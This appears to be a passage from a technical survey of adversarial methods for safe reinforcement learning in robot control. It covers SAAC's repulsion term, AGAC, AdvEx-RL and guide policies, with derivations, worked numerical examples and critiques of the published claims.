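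The two groups also measure different things. A robot can earn a higher average return on Walker-Run without falling less often, and one with a low crash penalty may still be slow. An agent that is seldom attacked in dangerous states might also recover poorly from such attacks. RACER's final test partly addresses this concern. It used a new adversary whose only objective was to lower the agent's return, and RACER's agents did no worse than the others.

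### Rewarding restraint in a driving task

An adversary can also earn a reward for restraint wherever the agent is. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. They observed three failures in the zero-sum version:

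- The agent became too cautious to drive well.
- It failed early in training and never recovered.
- The adversary always pushed at full strength, so the agent adapted to that one pattern and did poorly under others.

They therefore changed the adversary's reward to −r₁ + r_c, where r₁ is the agent's reward. The bonus r_c adds 3 points per step for each of the two disturbances that stays below its limit. Early in training, a weak agent fails under almost any disturbance, so the adversary can collect the bonus by keeping disturbances below their limits and lose little by doing so. As the agent improves, the adversary has to exceed the limits, and lose some of the bonus, to reduce the agent's reward.

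The researchers combined each reward with two training schemes, RARL's alternation and fictitious self-play. In fictitious self-play, each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. The bonus with fictitious self-play gave the best results. The car trained this way never left the road against an adversary trained on the finished agent, while the performance of a car trained without disturbances dropped quickly as the adversary improved.

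The researchers also tested the cars with slower steering and with different distances between the axles. Only the combination improved safety over ordinary training, though it slightly reduced driving reward; the bonus alone did not improve safety. Most of the other adversarial methods were less safe and less efficient than the ordinary controller. All tests were in simulation, and the researchers trained only one controller per method, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the random seed.

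### Attacks that leave the task achievable

A fixed limit on the adversary's strength doesn't account for the same disturbance being harmless in one place and fatal in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. If the agent can take a detour, it learns to do so from attacks near the bridge. If it has to cross, strong attacks on the bridge make the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing from them.

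Their rule sets the limit separately for each state and action. An attack is permissible only if the best policy adapted to that attack could still earn at least

worst + α × (normal − worst),

where "normal" is the best return without an attack and "worst" is the best return under the strongest attack. If these are 100 and 20, then α = 0.6 requires that at least 68 remains achievable. A strong disturbance on open ground might leave 90 and is permissible. If the same disturbance on the bridge would leave only 20, the adversary has to weaken it there.

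α also determines when the agent learns to prefer a safer route. The route's gain in the worst case must exceed roughly α/(1−α) times its loss under normal conditions. At α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that normally loses 10 units of reward must gain more than 15 in the worst case. If the strongest attack would remove all reward on every route, no route is safer than another in the worst case, and the agent keeps its original one. It can then learn to recover from disturbances but not to avoid dangerous places.

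With neural networks, the best adapted policy is unknown, so the algorithm substitutes a delayed copy of the agent. A critic learns to predict this copy's return for each attack strength. At each step, the algorithm finds the largest strength, out of 40 candidates, that meets the rule, then draws a random strength that has only a 1% chance of exceeding it. The practical rule therefore preserves only what the current agent can achieve, rather than what the best possible agent could.

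Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with false observations, starting from an agent trained with soft actor-critic. Agents trained at a constant attack strength did well at that strength but poorly at others. Training with random strengths gave broader protection. The new method at α = 0.6 did better still at every strength in the main test and also had a higher return without an attack. In tests with other kinds of attack, agents trained for one strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength.

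These results come from three seeds on one robot, with an adversary that only falsifies observations. The method remains untested with neural networks against an adversary that changes the robot's movement, as in the bridge example.

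## Pushing the agent's policy away from an unsafe policy

The adversaries described so far disturb the agent or change the random outcomes it faces. In Flet-Berliac and Basu's SAAC (Safe Adversarially guided Actor-Critic), the adversary instead learns from the agent's recorded steps which actions are dangerous, without ever acting on the system. The agent earns a bonus for behaving differently from the adversary. The idea grew out of *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic* (2021), an exploration method in which the adversary learns to predict the agent's actions and the agent tries to make those predictions wrong.

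### From a penalty to a second policy

SAAC starts from the Lagrangian penalty of the first section. Apart from the constant that contains the safety limit d, the objective is

V(π_θ) − β₀ρ(π_θ),

where V is the expected return, ρ is the risk and the multiplier β₀ ≥ 0 is the price of risk. Flet-Berliac and Basu argue that existing ways of estimating ρ scale poorly and give noisy results. They therefore train an adversary to maximise the risk and use its value in place of ρ:

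for the agent: maximise V(π_θ) − β₀V_risk(π_ω),

for the adversary: maximise V_risk(π_ω).

As written, the agent's objective does not train it to avoid risk, because the second term does not depend on the agent's weights θ. The next step of the derivation fixes this by averaging the adversary's critic Q_ω(s, a) over the agent's actions. Q_ω(s, a) is the risk if the agent takes action a now and the adversary chooses every action after that.

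When the risk is a count of broken constraints, the adversary's problem is an ordinary search for the most dangerous policy and does not depend on the agent's policy. The two players therefore cannot cycle as they did in the game uv. The agent affects the adversary only through the data it collects.

### The derivation, line by line

Both players also receive an entropy bonus with temperature α₀. In each state, the agent maximises

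E[Q_θ] + α₀H(π_θ) − β₀E[Q_ω] − α₀β₀H(π_ω),

where Q_θ is the critic for the task and both averages are over the agent's actions. The last term does not depend on θ, so it drops out.

The adversary maximises its own average of Q_ω plus α₀H(π_ω). As in soft actor-critic, its best policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π_ω* = exp(Q_ω/α₀) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

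Q_ω = α₀ ln π_ω* + α₀ ln Z.

Substituting this into the agent's objective, and dropping ln Z because it does not depend on θ, leaves

E[Q_θ] + α₀H(π_θ) − α₀β₀E[ln π_ω*].

By definition, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ω*) = E[ln π_θ] − E[ln π_ω*], and E[ln π_θ] is −H(π_θ). Therefore

−E[ln π_ω*] = H(π_θ) + KL(π_θ ‖ π_ω*).

Inserting this gives

E[Q_θ] + α₀(1 + β₀)H(π_θ) + α₀β₀KL(π_θ ‖ π_ω*).

With α = α₀(1 + β₀) and β = α₀β₀, the agent's objective becomes

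E[Q_θ] + αH(π_θ) + βKL(π_θ ‖ π_ω*).

The last term is the repulsion term. The risk penalty has become a bonus for distance from the adversary's policy and a larger bonus for randomness.

Flet-Berliac and Basu write the first two terms as a KL divergence between the agent's policy and one proportional to exp(Q_θ/α). Their final formula omits the factor α in front of this divergence, which makes the repulsion α times too strong. Their training loss weights the terms correctly.

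The derivation also works backwards. The objective before the substitution was E[Q_θ − β₀Q_ω] + α₀H(π_θ), so the agent's best policy is

π_θ ∝ exp((Q_θ − β₀Q_ω)/α₀).

This is soft actor-critic with β₀ times the adversary's critic subtracted from the task critic. With a perfect adversary, repulsion between the policies is therefore equivalent to a penalty on the task critic. The adversary's policy still affects the training of Q_ω, because it determines which actions follow the agent's.

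### A worked example

Suppose a robot can step fast, step carefully or stop, and let α₀ = β₀ = 1, so that α = 2 and β = 1.

| | Fast | Careful | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task value Q_θ | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Risk value Q_ω | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversary's best policy | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Agent without the risk penalty | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Agent with repulsion | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

Subtracting the risk values from the task values leaves 0, 1.5 and 0, and the exponentials of these numbers give the last row. The agent's average risk value falls from 1.15 to 0.31, but its average task value also falls, from 1.67 to 1.35. The agent's KL divergence from the adversary rises from 0.21 to 1.10.

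The agent now stops as often as it steps fast, because the two actions have the same value after the penalty. With this penalty weight, it still takes the dangerous step about one time in seven. Like any Lagrangian penalty, the repulsion term makes dangerous actions rarer but does not rule them out.

### Assuming that the most dangerous policy will follow

SAAC trains its cost critic as if the adversary will choose the later actions, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian method trains its critic as if the agent will choose them. This difference can make SAAC's agent either too cautious or not cautious enough.

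Suppose a robot can walk along the edge of a drop or some distance away from it. A fall counts as 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the robot never missteps, an ordinary cost critic gives both routes a risk of 0. SAAC's critic reflects how soon the adversary could make the robot fall. Ignoring entropy, the risk is 0.99 if the adversary needs one more step and 0.82 if it needs twenty. The agent therefore keeps away from the edge, which gives it a margin for error but is a disadvantage if the task requires walking there.

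Suppose the adversary can topple the robot within five steps from anywhere. A careful step has a risk of 0.99⁵ = 0.951. A reckless step with a 0.2 chance of an immediate fall has a risk of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.951 = 0.961. The difference is only 0.01, whereas an ordinary critic for an otherwise careful agent would give a difference of 0.2. SAAC's critic estimates risk as if the robot will fall anyway, so a real increase in the chance of a fall barely changes its estimate. This effect depends on the fall ending the episode. If the robot could fall again and each fall counted, the difference would be larger.

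### When the adversary is imperfect

The derivation requires the adversary's best policy π_ω*, but during training the agent faces some other policy π_ω. Apart from constants that the agent cannot affect, the true objective then exceeds the reduced one by

β[KL(π_θ ‖ π_ω*) − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ω)].

Flet-Berliac and Basu claim that the reduced objective is a strict lower bound on the true objective whenever π_ω differs from π_ω*. If so, raising the reduced objective would also raise a guaranteed minimum for the true one. They compare this to the EM algorithm, a statistical method that repeatedly raises a lower bound.

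The claim would hold only if the first divergence were always larger than the second. The robot example shows that either can be larger. The agent in this table uses its best policy from the last row of the previous table.

| Adversary's probabilities (fast, careful, stop) | KL(agent ‖ adversary) | True minus reduced objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 (best policy) | 1.10 | 0 |
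| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.07 | −1.97 |

The reduced objective is too low when the adversary is untrained and too high when it is overconfident. Adding a constant cannot make it a lower bound on the true objective, because it grows without limit as the adversary's probability for one of the agent's actions approaches zero, while the true objective stays finite. SAAC first appeared as a chapter of Flet-Berliac's thesis, *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control, Exploration and Safety* (2021), which gives the same derivation without the lower-bound claim.

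An imperfect adversary can also make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose turning hard left and turning hard right each have a risk value of 2, and going straight has a risk value of 0. The best adversary at temperature 1 turns left or right with probability 0.47 each. With β = 1, the term −β ln π_ω is then 0.76 for each turn and 2.76 for going straight, which matches the difference in risk. If the adversary instead turns left 90% of the time and chooses each other action 5% of the time, the term is 3.00 for both going straight and turning right, so it no longer pushes the agent away from turning right more than from going straight. Soft actor-critic's usual policy, with one mean and one spread, is prone to this error because it often cannot cover two separate dangerous actions.

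The adversary also never takes actions to test its risk estimates. In ordinary soft actor-critic, an agent that overestimates the value of an action tends to take it, and the resulting data helps correct the estimate. SAAC's adversary learns only from actions that the agent took, so its critic has to estimate the risk of other actions without data on them. If it overestimates the risk of one of them, the repulsion makes the agent less likely to take that action and produce the data that would correct the error. The advantage is that the adversary needs no episodes of its own and causes no accidents during training.

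### The training loop

SAAC uses two soft actor-critics that share one replay buffer. Only the agent's policy chooses actions while the algorithm collects data. Each update then has six steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps from the buffer.
2. Update the adversary's critic, then its policy.
3. Adjust β.
4. Update the agent's critic on the task reward.
5. Update the agent's policy with the repulsion term.
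6. Adjust α.

The agent's policy minimises the loss

E[α ln π_θ(a | s) − Q_θ(s, a) − β(ln π_θ,old(a | s) − ln π_ω,old(a | s))],

averaged over recorded states and the agent's current actions. "Old" refers to the weights from the previous iteration. The algorithm treats both logarithms in the repulsion term as fixed numbers for each action.

This works because, as with the entropy term, the change in the logarithm itself averages to zero, which leaves

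∇_θ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ω) = E[∇_θ ln π_θ × ln(π_θ/π_ω)].

The update is therefore correct on average as long as the old weights are close to the current ones. The agent's full gradient in a state is

E[∇_θ ln π_θ × (Q_θ − α ln π_θ + β ln(π_θ/π_ω))].

The repulsion term thus favours actions that the agent takes more often than the adversary does. In the example, an agent that starts with probabilities of 0.57 for the fast step, 0.35 for the careful step and 0.08 for stopping gets a repulsion bonus of 1.18 for the careful step and −0.32 for each of the other two actions. Although stopping is safe, the term penalises it because the agent stops even less often than the adversary. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes up for this by increasing the entropy bonus by 0.56 for the fast step, 1.06 for the careful step and 2.56 for stopping. Together, the two changes favour the careful step and stopping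 over the fast step by exactly 2, the difference in risk. Adding the repulsion term without increasing the entropy bonus would solve a different problem.

The implementation departs from the derivation in two places. First, the target for the agent's critic includes the later entropy bonuses but no later repulsion bonuses, so the critic does not fully evaluate the objective that the policy pursues. Second, the adversary's loss is

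E[α ln π_ω(a | s) − Q_ω(s, a)],

with the agent's temperature α, whereas the derivation needs the smaller α₀. Taken literally, this makes the adversary more random and the repulsion weaker. The effective price of risk becomes β/α, which equals β₀/(1 + β₀), instead of β₀. It can never reach 1, however large β₀ is. In the example it is 0.5, and the agent takes the fast step 33% of the time instead of 15%.

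### Tuning the strength of the repulsion

SAAC adjusts β by gradient descent on

E[ln β × (KL(π_θ ‖ π_ω) − A)],

where A is a target distance. The rule lowers β when the average divergence exceeds A and raises it when the divergence falls short. β therefore acts as the multiplier for a new constraint, which requires the agent to stay at least A away from the adversary.

The algorithm does not use the original safety limit d. A designer who can tolerate one fall in twenty episodes cannot enter that number and must instead choose a distance between the agent's policy and the adversary's. The same distance can correspond to very different amounts of risk. If all three of the robot's actions are equally safe, the adversary chooses uniformly at random. The agent's divergence from the adversary is then ln 3 − H(π_θ), so the agent can increase it only by acting less randomly, which does not make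 it safer.

The rule for α works against the rule for β, since it raises α when the agent's entropy is below a target. With three safe actions, the maximum entropy is 1.10. If the entropy target is 0.8, the agent can meet both requirements only if A is at most 0.30. If A is larger, α and β can keep increasing in response to each other. A is also a setting that SAAC adds to soft actor-critic, but Flet-Berliac and Basu count only the learning rate of β and do not state A's value.

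### When repulsion outweighs entropy

In the derivation, α − β always equals α₀, which is positive. Once an algorithm tunes α and β separately, nothing keeps β below α.

The KL divergence contains −H(π_θ), so the agent's objective for a given adversary is

E[Q_θ] + (α − β)H(π_θ) − βE[ln π_ω].

When α exceeds β, this objective is concave in the action probabilities and has a single best policy. When β exceeds α, the objective penalizes randomness instead of rewarding it and becomes convex. Its maximum is then a policy that always takes the same action.

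For instance, suppose α = 2 and β = 3 in the robot example, and the adversary follows its best policy. Always stepping fast scores 2.72, always stepping carefully scores 8.22 and always stopping scores 6.72. Each of these policies is a local optimum, because adding a little randomness lowers the score by more than shifting toward a better action can raise it. In this example, training from most starting points leads to the careful step. When the scores are closer together, the outcome depends more on where training starts, and an agent can settle on a dangerous action.

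This problem does not arise when β stays well below α. Flet-Berliac and Basu do not report the values that α and β reached, so it is unclear whether β stayed that low in their runs.

### Three critics for the adversary

A designer chooses what the adversary looks for by choosing its critic. Flet-Berliac and Basu tested three versions.

*Constraints (SAAC-Cons).* The adversary receives a reward of 1 when "all the constraints have been broken" and 0 otherwise, and its critic learns from these rewards in the usual way. Taken literally, the published definition means that the adversary gets no reward when a robot exceeds one joint limit but respects the others.

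In the CVaR variant (SAAC-CVaR), a network predicts the distribution of the agent's return as a list of quantiles. The adversary's critic is minus the average of the lowest quarter of these quantiles, so the adversary prefers actions whose worst returns are low. For the two gaits in the first section, the worst 25% of returns average 8 for the steady gait and 4 for the fast one. The adversary's values are therefore −8 and −4, and it chooses the fast gait. The repulsion then pushes the agent towards the steady gait, which it prefers once β₀ exceeds 0.125.

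*Mean and standard deviation (SAAC-MSD).* The published critic is

Q_ω(s, a) = Q_θ(s, a) + λ × (standard deviation of Q_θ), with λ = −1.

This critic has the opposite sign to the CVaR critic. The fast gait has a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so its value is 4, while the steady gait's value is 8. An adversary that maximises this critic chooses the steady gait, and the repulsion pushes the agent towards the fast one. The formula measures how good an action is for a cautious agent, so a risk-seeking adversary would need to maximise its negative.

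The standard deviation causes a second problem. Flet-Berliac and Basu estimate it from the state-action pairs in the current batch. If they compute a single number for the whole batch, it measures how much expected returns differ between those pairs, and it is the same for every action. Adding it to the value of every action would not change the adversary's policy, so the adversary would learn to do the task well.

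The outcome depends on the adversary's temperature. With the temperature α₀ from the derivation and β₀ = 1, the penalty cancels the task values and the agent chooses actions entirely at random. With the temperature α from the published loss, the agent and adversary can converge to the same policy. The repulsion then disappears, leaving ordinary soft actor-critic, at least until the tuning rule raises β above α because the distance between the two policies is zero.

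Reversing the sign would not make this version risk-averse either. The adversary would seek low task values, and the repulsion would make the agent greedier. In the three-action example with α₀ = β₀ = 1, the agent would take the fast step 72% of the time. A risk-seeking adversary needs an estimate of spread for each action, such as the one that Clements and colleagues' quantile networks provide.

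Flet-Berliac gives the same formula and batch estimate in the thesis. The paper and the thesis link only to the code for the test tasks, which does not show how SAAC computed this critic, so the program may have used a different formula from the published one.

### What the experiments found

Flet-Berliac and Basu tested SAAC on simulated walking robots with safety constraints. They trained each agent for one million steps, using nine random seeds per experiment. The two-legged walker has six motors, and its constraints limited joint angles and speeds. The table gives the total number of failures during training, with the standard deviation across seeds. Learning speed is how quickly each method reached the maximum average return, relative to soft actor-critic.

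| Method | Learning speed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 1 | 65.9 ± 17.3 |
| SAAC-Cons | 1.33 | 48.7 ± 16.0 |
| SAAC-CVaR | 2.02 | 54.4 ± 15.4 |
| SAAC-MSD | 2.21 | 19.3 ± 3.0 |

SAAC-MSD had 71% fewer failures than soft actor-critic, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The other two versions reduced failures by 26% and 17%. With nine seeds, the reduction for SAAC-CVaR could be due to chance, and the one for SAAC-Cons is only slightly larger than chance would explain.

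These counts measure safety during learning, which matters for a robot that trains in the real world, but they do not show how often the finished policy fails. A method that learns faster may also fail less because it spends less time with a poorly trained policy. If failures fell in proportion to learning time, SAAC-MSD would have had about 30 and SAAC-CVaR about 33. SAAC-MSD actually had fewer and SAAC-CVaR had many more, so speed alone does not explain the results.

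Flet-Berliac and Basu then compared SAAC-MSD with other methods on a four-legged robot with twelve motors. The robot had to keep its torso upright in one task and respect joint limits in the other. Two of the other methods are versions of TQC, which predicts the distribution of returns and discards the highest predictions to avoid overestimating the value of actions. TQC-CVaR discards the top 16%.

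| Method | Failures, upright torso | Failures, joint limits |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 8,444 ± 696 | 12,583 ± 997 |
| TQC | 8,298 ± 698 | 11,739 ± 996 |
| TQC-CVaR | 6,298 ± 1,079 | 9,016 ± 1,011 |
| SAAC-MSD | 4,633 ± 657 | 8,069 ± 803 |

SAAC-MSD had 45% fewer failures than soft actor-critic on the first task and 36% fewer on the second. It also learned 1.19 and 1.27 times as fast, respectively. Its lead over TQC-CVaR was clear on the upright task (26%) but smaller and less certain with joint limits (11%). TQC-CVaR is also only mildly risk-averse, because discarding the top 16% of predictions leaves roughly the average over the worst 84% of outcomes, whereas SAAC-CVaR's adversary uses the worst 25%.

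SAAC-MSD, the most successful version, fits the theory least well. Its critic comes entirely from the task critic, so its adversary receives no information about which actions break the constraints. Only SAAC-Cons directly tests whether pushing the agent away from a constraint-breaking policy helps, and it has results for only one robot. Its gain is modest, which may be partly because there were too few failures to learn from, since even soft actor-critic failed only about 66 times on the walker in a million steps.

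The reduction in failures could have causes other than avoiding danger. Even an untrained adversary changes the agent's behaviour, because rewarding the agent for differing from a uniformly random policy makes its actions less random. Smoother, more consistent movements could by themselves break fewer joint-speed limits. A control run with a fixed random adversary would separate this effect from the benefit of a trained adversary, but the published experiments do not include such a run.

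Flet-Berliac and Basu also compared the states that the walker visited under SAAC and under soft actor-critic. They reduced the walker's 18 measurements to two dimensions and plotted the states at four stages of training. The plots for the two methods looked alike at the start and differed clearly between 200,000 and 600,000 steps. The researchers conclude that SAAC kept the agent in safe regions. The plots show that the agents behaved differently, but the axes do not measure safety, so the failure counts are still the evidence for safety.

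### The missing Lagrangian baseline

None of the baselines compared with SAAC used the constraints in training. Soft actor-critic and TQC maximise the task return, and TQC-CVaR reduces only the risk of low returns. The experiments therefore do not show whether SAAC is better than adding a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, which is the ordinary way to enforce a constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) uses that combination as one of its standard baselines. *WCSAC*, by Yang, Simão and colleagues, had already extended soft actor-critic to constraints on the tail of the safety cost.

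A Lagrangian baseline would be particularly informative because, with a perfect adversary, SAAC reduces to a penalty on a critic. Both methods would subtract a multiple of the risk, but the Lagrangian method would use the risk under the agent's own future actions, while SAAC-Cons uses the risk under the adversary's. Running both with the same constraint signal and tuning effort would test whether training a second policy improves safety enough to justify its extra networks and settings.

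## Other uses of distance between policies, and when distance brings safety

SAAC's repulsion term can make an agent safer only because the adversary is trained to seek danger. SAAC builds on *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic*, an exploration method in which the adversary learns to copy the agent, and a term of the same form encourages exploration instead.

### An adversary that imitates the agent

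The method, AGAC for short, adds an adversary to PPO. The adversary's policy π_ω learns to predict the agent's actions by minimising KL(π_θ ‖ π_ω) in the states that the agent visits. For each action, the agent receives a bonus on top of the usual advantage:

c [ln π_θ(a | s) − ln π_ω(a | s)],

where c sets its weight. Averaged over the agent's actions, the bonus is c times the KL divergence between the two policies, and the critic's target includes this average.

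A perfect copy would make the bonus zero for every action. The adversary therefore learns at 0.3 times the agent's learning rate, so that it resembles a mixture of the agent's earlier policies. In a simplified version of the algorithm, each update maximises

E[Q] − c KL(π ‖ π_current) + c KL(π ‖ π_ω) + αH(π).

The agent stays close to its current policy and moves away from its earlier ones. In effect, the bonus favours actions the agent has recently begun to choose more often.

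Suppose the robot from the previous section has begun to replace careful steps with fast ones. The table gives the robot's bonus at c = 1 with an adversary that imitates it with a delay, and with SAAC's best adversary, which looks for danger.

| | Fast | Careful | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Imitating adversary | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Bonus for differing from it | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0 |
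| Danger-seeking adversary | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Bonus for differing from it | −0.68 | 1.32 | 0.63 |

The imitator speeds up the change to fast steps, however dangerous they are, and the danger-seeking adversary opposes it.

The two uses also need different schedules. AGAC steadily lowers c to zero during training because the bonus helps mainly before the agent has found any reward, and could later keep the agent exploring when it should be solving the task. A safety term cannot fade out this way because the danger remains at the end of training.

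AGAC worked well as an exploration method. In VizDoom, a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms, the agent earns a reward only at the goal, which is 270 steps away by the best route. AGAC had an average return of 0.96 after four million steps. Two of the five competing methods needed six million steps to reach 0.95, and the other three had not found the goal after ten million. AGAC also averaged between 0.52 and 0.95 on six puzzle tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds whose layout changes every episode. On three of those tasks, no other method scored above zero. AGAC also used a count of visited states in MiniGrid, so VizDoom is the cleaner test of the bonus. AGAC reached the goal of a ten-room maze in about 15% of episodes even when the researchers removed all reward, whereas an agent acting at random never did.

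### AdvEx-RL: a separate policy for safety

SAAC puts the task and the repulsion into one objective. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep them apart. Their method, AdvEx-RL, works in three steps:

1. **Learn to be unsafe.** An adversary trained with soft actor-critic maximises the discounted cost of safety violations plus an entropy bonus. Its critic Q_ω(s, a) estimates the cost still to come.
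2. **Learn to differ from the adversary.** A safety policy, which ignores the task, maximises its KL divergence from the adversary. It practises from states that the adversary, the task policy or random actions have reached, so that it learns to escape from trouble.
3. **Switch when necessary.** An ordinary task policy controls the system. Whenever Q_ω(s, a) for its chosen action exceeds a threshold, a "shield" replaces that action with one from the safety policy.

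As in SAAC, the critic's value reflects how soon the adversary could cause a violation, so the threshold works roughly like a minimum distance from a violation, measured in time. With the SAAC example's cost of 1 per violation and discount factor of 0.99, a threshold of 0.9 makes the shield act when the adversary is ten or fewer steps from causing a violation. Rahman and colleagues choose the threshold for each task by testing several values.

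The adversary in AdvEx-RL acts on the system and learns to violate the safety constraints by violating them many times. This gives it better data on danger than SAAC's adversary, which learns only from the agent's own steps, but this first stage of training has to take place in a simulator or on a system where violations do no harm.

### Tests of AdvEx-RL

Rahman and colleagues tested the method mainly on three navigation tasks, in which the agent must reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. They compared it with soft actor-critic and six methods that account for safety or risk, including Lagrangian relaxation, which was not a baseline in the SAAC experiments, and Recovery RL, which also switches to a separate policy near danger.

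The tests disturbed the agents' actions, either at random or with the most harmful actions an opponent could find. The baselines were almost perfectly safe without disturbances, but most deteriorated sharply as disturbances became more frequent, especially under the opponent's actions. AdvEx-RL's safety score stayed above 75%, and it also did best on a task whose dynamics varied ten times as much as in training. Recovery RL came second in safety, and plain soft actor-critic did better than expected, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to its entropy bonus.

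The safety score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before the first violation. An agent that crashes three quarters of the way through every episode would score 75%. The score therefore does not measure the proportion of safe episodes, which a designer with a limit on accidents needs to know.

AdvEx-RL's safety could come from the task policy, the safety policy or the shield. Rahman and colleagues ran an ablation to measure the safety policy's share, but they put it in an online appendix and report no figures from it in the paper. Without those figures, the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from diverging from the adversary and how much from a shield that detects danger well. Another fallback, such as stopping, might work about as well as the safety policy with the same shield.

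Switching between two policies can also trap an agent. For example, the task policy heads for a narrow gap, and the shield hands control to the safety policy, which backs away. The task policy then heads for the gap again. Rahman and colleagues searched for such deadlocks in 100,000 test episodes, looking 20 steps ahead for repeated cycles, and found none in AdvEx-RL or the baselines, though the search could have missed longer cycles. They add that a deadlock may be acceptable for an expensive robot that can wait for a human operator.

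### Does more divergence mean fewer violations?

Rahman and colleagues present a theorem that a policy becomes less likely to violate safety as its KL divergence from the adversary increases. An example with a single decision refutes this as a general claim. Suppose an agent can walk over a cliff, into a pit or along a safe path, and the adversary chooses the cliff with probability 0.98 and the pit and the safe path with probability 0.01 each.

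| Agent's policy | KL(agent ‖ adversary) | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Pit or path, equally often | ln 50 = 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Always the path | ln 100 = 4.6 | 0 |
| Always the pit | ln 100 = 4.6 | 1 |

A policy that always chooses the pit is as far from the adversary's policy as one that always chooses the path. An agent that moves from the first row to the last increases its divergence and doubles its chance of a violation. If the adversary's probabilities for the pit and the path were 0.005 and 0.015, an agent that maximises divergence would always choose the pit, which would give a divergence of 5.3, compared with 4.2 for the path.

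The proof goes wrong in two places. It first derives that a policy's expected cost is proportional to −KL(π ‖ π_ω). Since neither costs nor KL divergences can be negative, this can hold with a positive factor only if both are zero. It then gives an inequality that rearranges to

expected cost ≤ constant + KL(π ‖ π_ω).

This is a ceiling on the cost, and it rises as the divergence grows, so it gives no reason to expect fewer violations.

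AdvEx-RL's training objective for the safety policy rewards divergence from the adversary and subtracts an estimate of future cost, based on the adversary's critic. (As printed, the formula has the wrong sign in front of ln π_ω and would reward resemblance to the adversary, but the text describes the opposite.) If the cost estimate is 1 for the pit and 0 for the path, it breaks the tie in the table in favor of the path. However, the pit can still score higher if the adversary is less likely to choose it. With adversary probabilities of 0.005 for the pit and 0.015 for the path, the pit scores 5.3 − 1 = 4.3, slightly more than the path's 4.2.

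### When the theorem's conclusion holds

Entropy regularisation is meant to produce a different adversary from the one in the counterexample. If the cliff and the pit are equally harmful, an adversary with an entropy bonus does better by mixing them than by always choosing one. Suppose each has a cost of 1, the path has a cost of 0, and the temperature α is 0.2. The adversary's best policy is proportional to exp(cost/α), so it chooses the cliff and the pit with probability 0.498 each and the path with probability 0.003. A policy that always chooses the pit now has a divergence of 0.7 from the adversary, and a policy that always chooses the path has a divergence of 5.7.

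A policy that always takes action a has a divergence of −ln π_ω(a | s) from the adversary. For the best entropy-regularised adversary, this equals a constant minus Q_ω(s, a)/α, so a less dangerous action is always further from the adversary. Distance then measures safety exactly, as in the derivation of SAAC's repulsion term, but only under several conditions.

The first is the entropy bonus. Rahman and colleagues assume that the adversary has explored enough and maximises the cost, but an adversary that always walks over the cliff also maximises the cost. Their theorem also requires that the adversary divide its choices among all dangerous actions according to how harmful they are.

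The adversary must also have tried those actions, including ones far from where it usually causes an accident. A violation ends the episode in these tasks, so an adversary that finds a cliff near the start gains little by looking for a pit beyond it. Its critic's estimates may then be wrong in the places that a competent agent will visit.

The adversary's network must be able to represent several dangers at once. Soft actor-critic's usual policy often cannot do this, and the limitation may affect both SAAC and AdvEx-RL.

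The temperature matters as well. If the penalty for the pit is only 0.5 and α is 0.05, the best adversary gives the pit a probability of 0.00005 and the path a probability of 0.000000002. The order is still right, but a trained network is unlikely to reproduce such small numbers accurately, and the logarithm magnifies its errors.

Finally, every state must have at least one safe action, as Rahman and colleagues assume. If every action leads to an accident, moving away from one unsafe action only means choosing another.

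Where these conditions hold, the distance carries no information beyond the adversary's critic, as with SAAC. Where they fail, the distance can mislead.

### Staying close to a safe policy

The reverse design keeps the agent close to a policy that the designer supplies and that is known to be safe. This avoids the question of where "away from danger" leads. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (Daoudi, Robu and colleagues, 2023), the safe policy covers only part of the state space, and a confidence function λ(s) between 0 and 1 indicates where it is reliable.

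Part of the study concerns "repulsive policies", which are scripted emergency procedures that drive the system away from a forbidden zone. Despite the name, the agent imitates these policies instead of moving away from them.

Daoudi and colleagues compared three ways of using a guide with soft actor-critic. The strict version executes the guide's action wherever confidence is high. The penalty version lets the agent act freely but penalizes distance from the guide, like a Lagrangian penalty with a preset weight. Their own version adds a learned correction to the guide's action and limits the correction's size to Φ. If the guide commands 0.2 and Φ is 0.1, the system executes an action between 0.1 and 0.3. The correction starts at zero and may grow to its full size during training.

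The table gives results on three tasks with forbidden zones. A score of 1 would mean the agent matched the best observed return in every episode, so the score depends on the agent's behaviour during learning as well as afterwards.

| Task | No guide | Guide's action | Distance penalty | Limited correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Moving in a circle | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
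| Reaching a target | −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The strict version and the limited correction kept the agent out of the forbidden zones throughout learning, as long as Φ was not too large. The penalty version entered them repeatedly, mostly early in training. A heavier penalty did not reliably help, since on the cart task a weight of 0.5 kept the agent safe but weights of 1, 2 and 5 did not. The penalty version did much better, scoring 0.70 to 0.90, when guides only had to lead the agent towards a goal and accidents did not matter.

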